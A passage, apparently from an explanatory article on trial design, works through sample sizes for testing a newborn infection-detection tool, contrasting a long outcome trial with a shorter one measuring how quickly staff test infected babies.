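Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. The trial would need about 9,400 babies in each group, so enrolment would take more than nine years. If the hospital randomises nurses instead of babies, it needs more babies, because those with the same nurse tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues increased their sample by half to allow for this, and the same increase would extend the newborn trial to about 14 years.

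A trial that measures quality of care can finish far sooner. Suppose staff now test half of infected babies within an hour of the first recorded sign, and the tool would raise this to 70%. By the same formula, the trial would need about 90 infected babies in each group, and the unit could finish in under three years even if it increased the sample by half. The hospital should take the times from the monitors and the laboratory rather than from notes that the tool might influence. It should also count tests on uninfected babies to check whether staff are simply testing more babies overall.

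Earlier testing would be a good sign, but it wouldn't prove that fewer babies become seriously ill. To find that out, the hospital would have to run the trial jointly with other newborn units, all using the same version of the tool and the same definition of serious illness.
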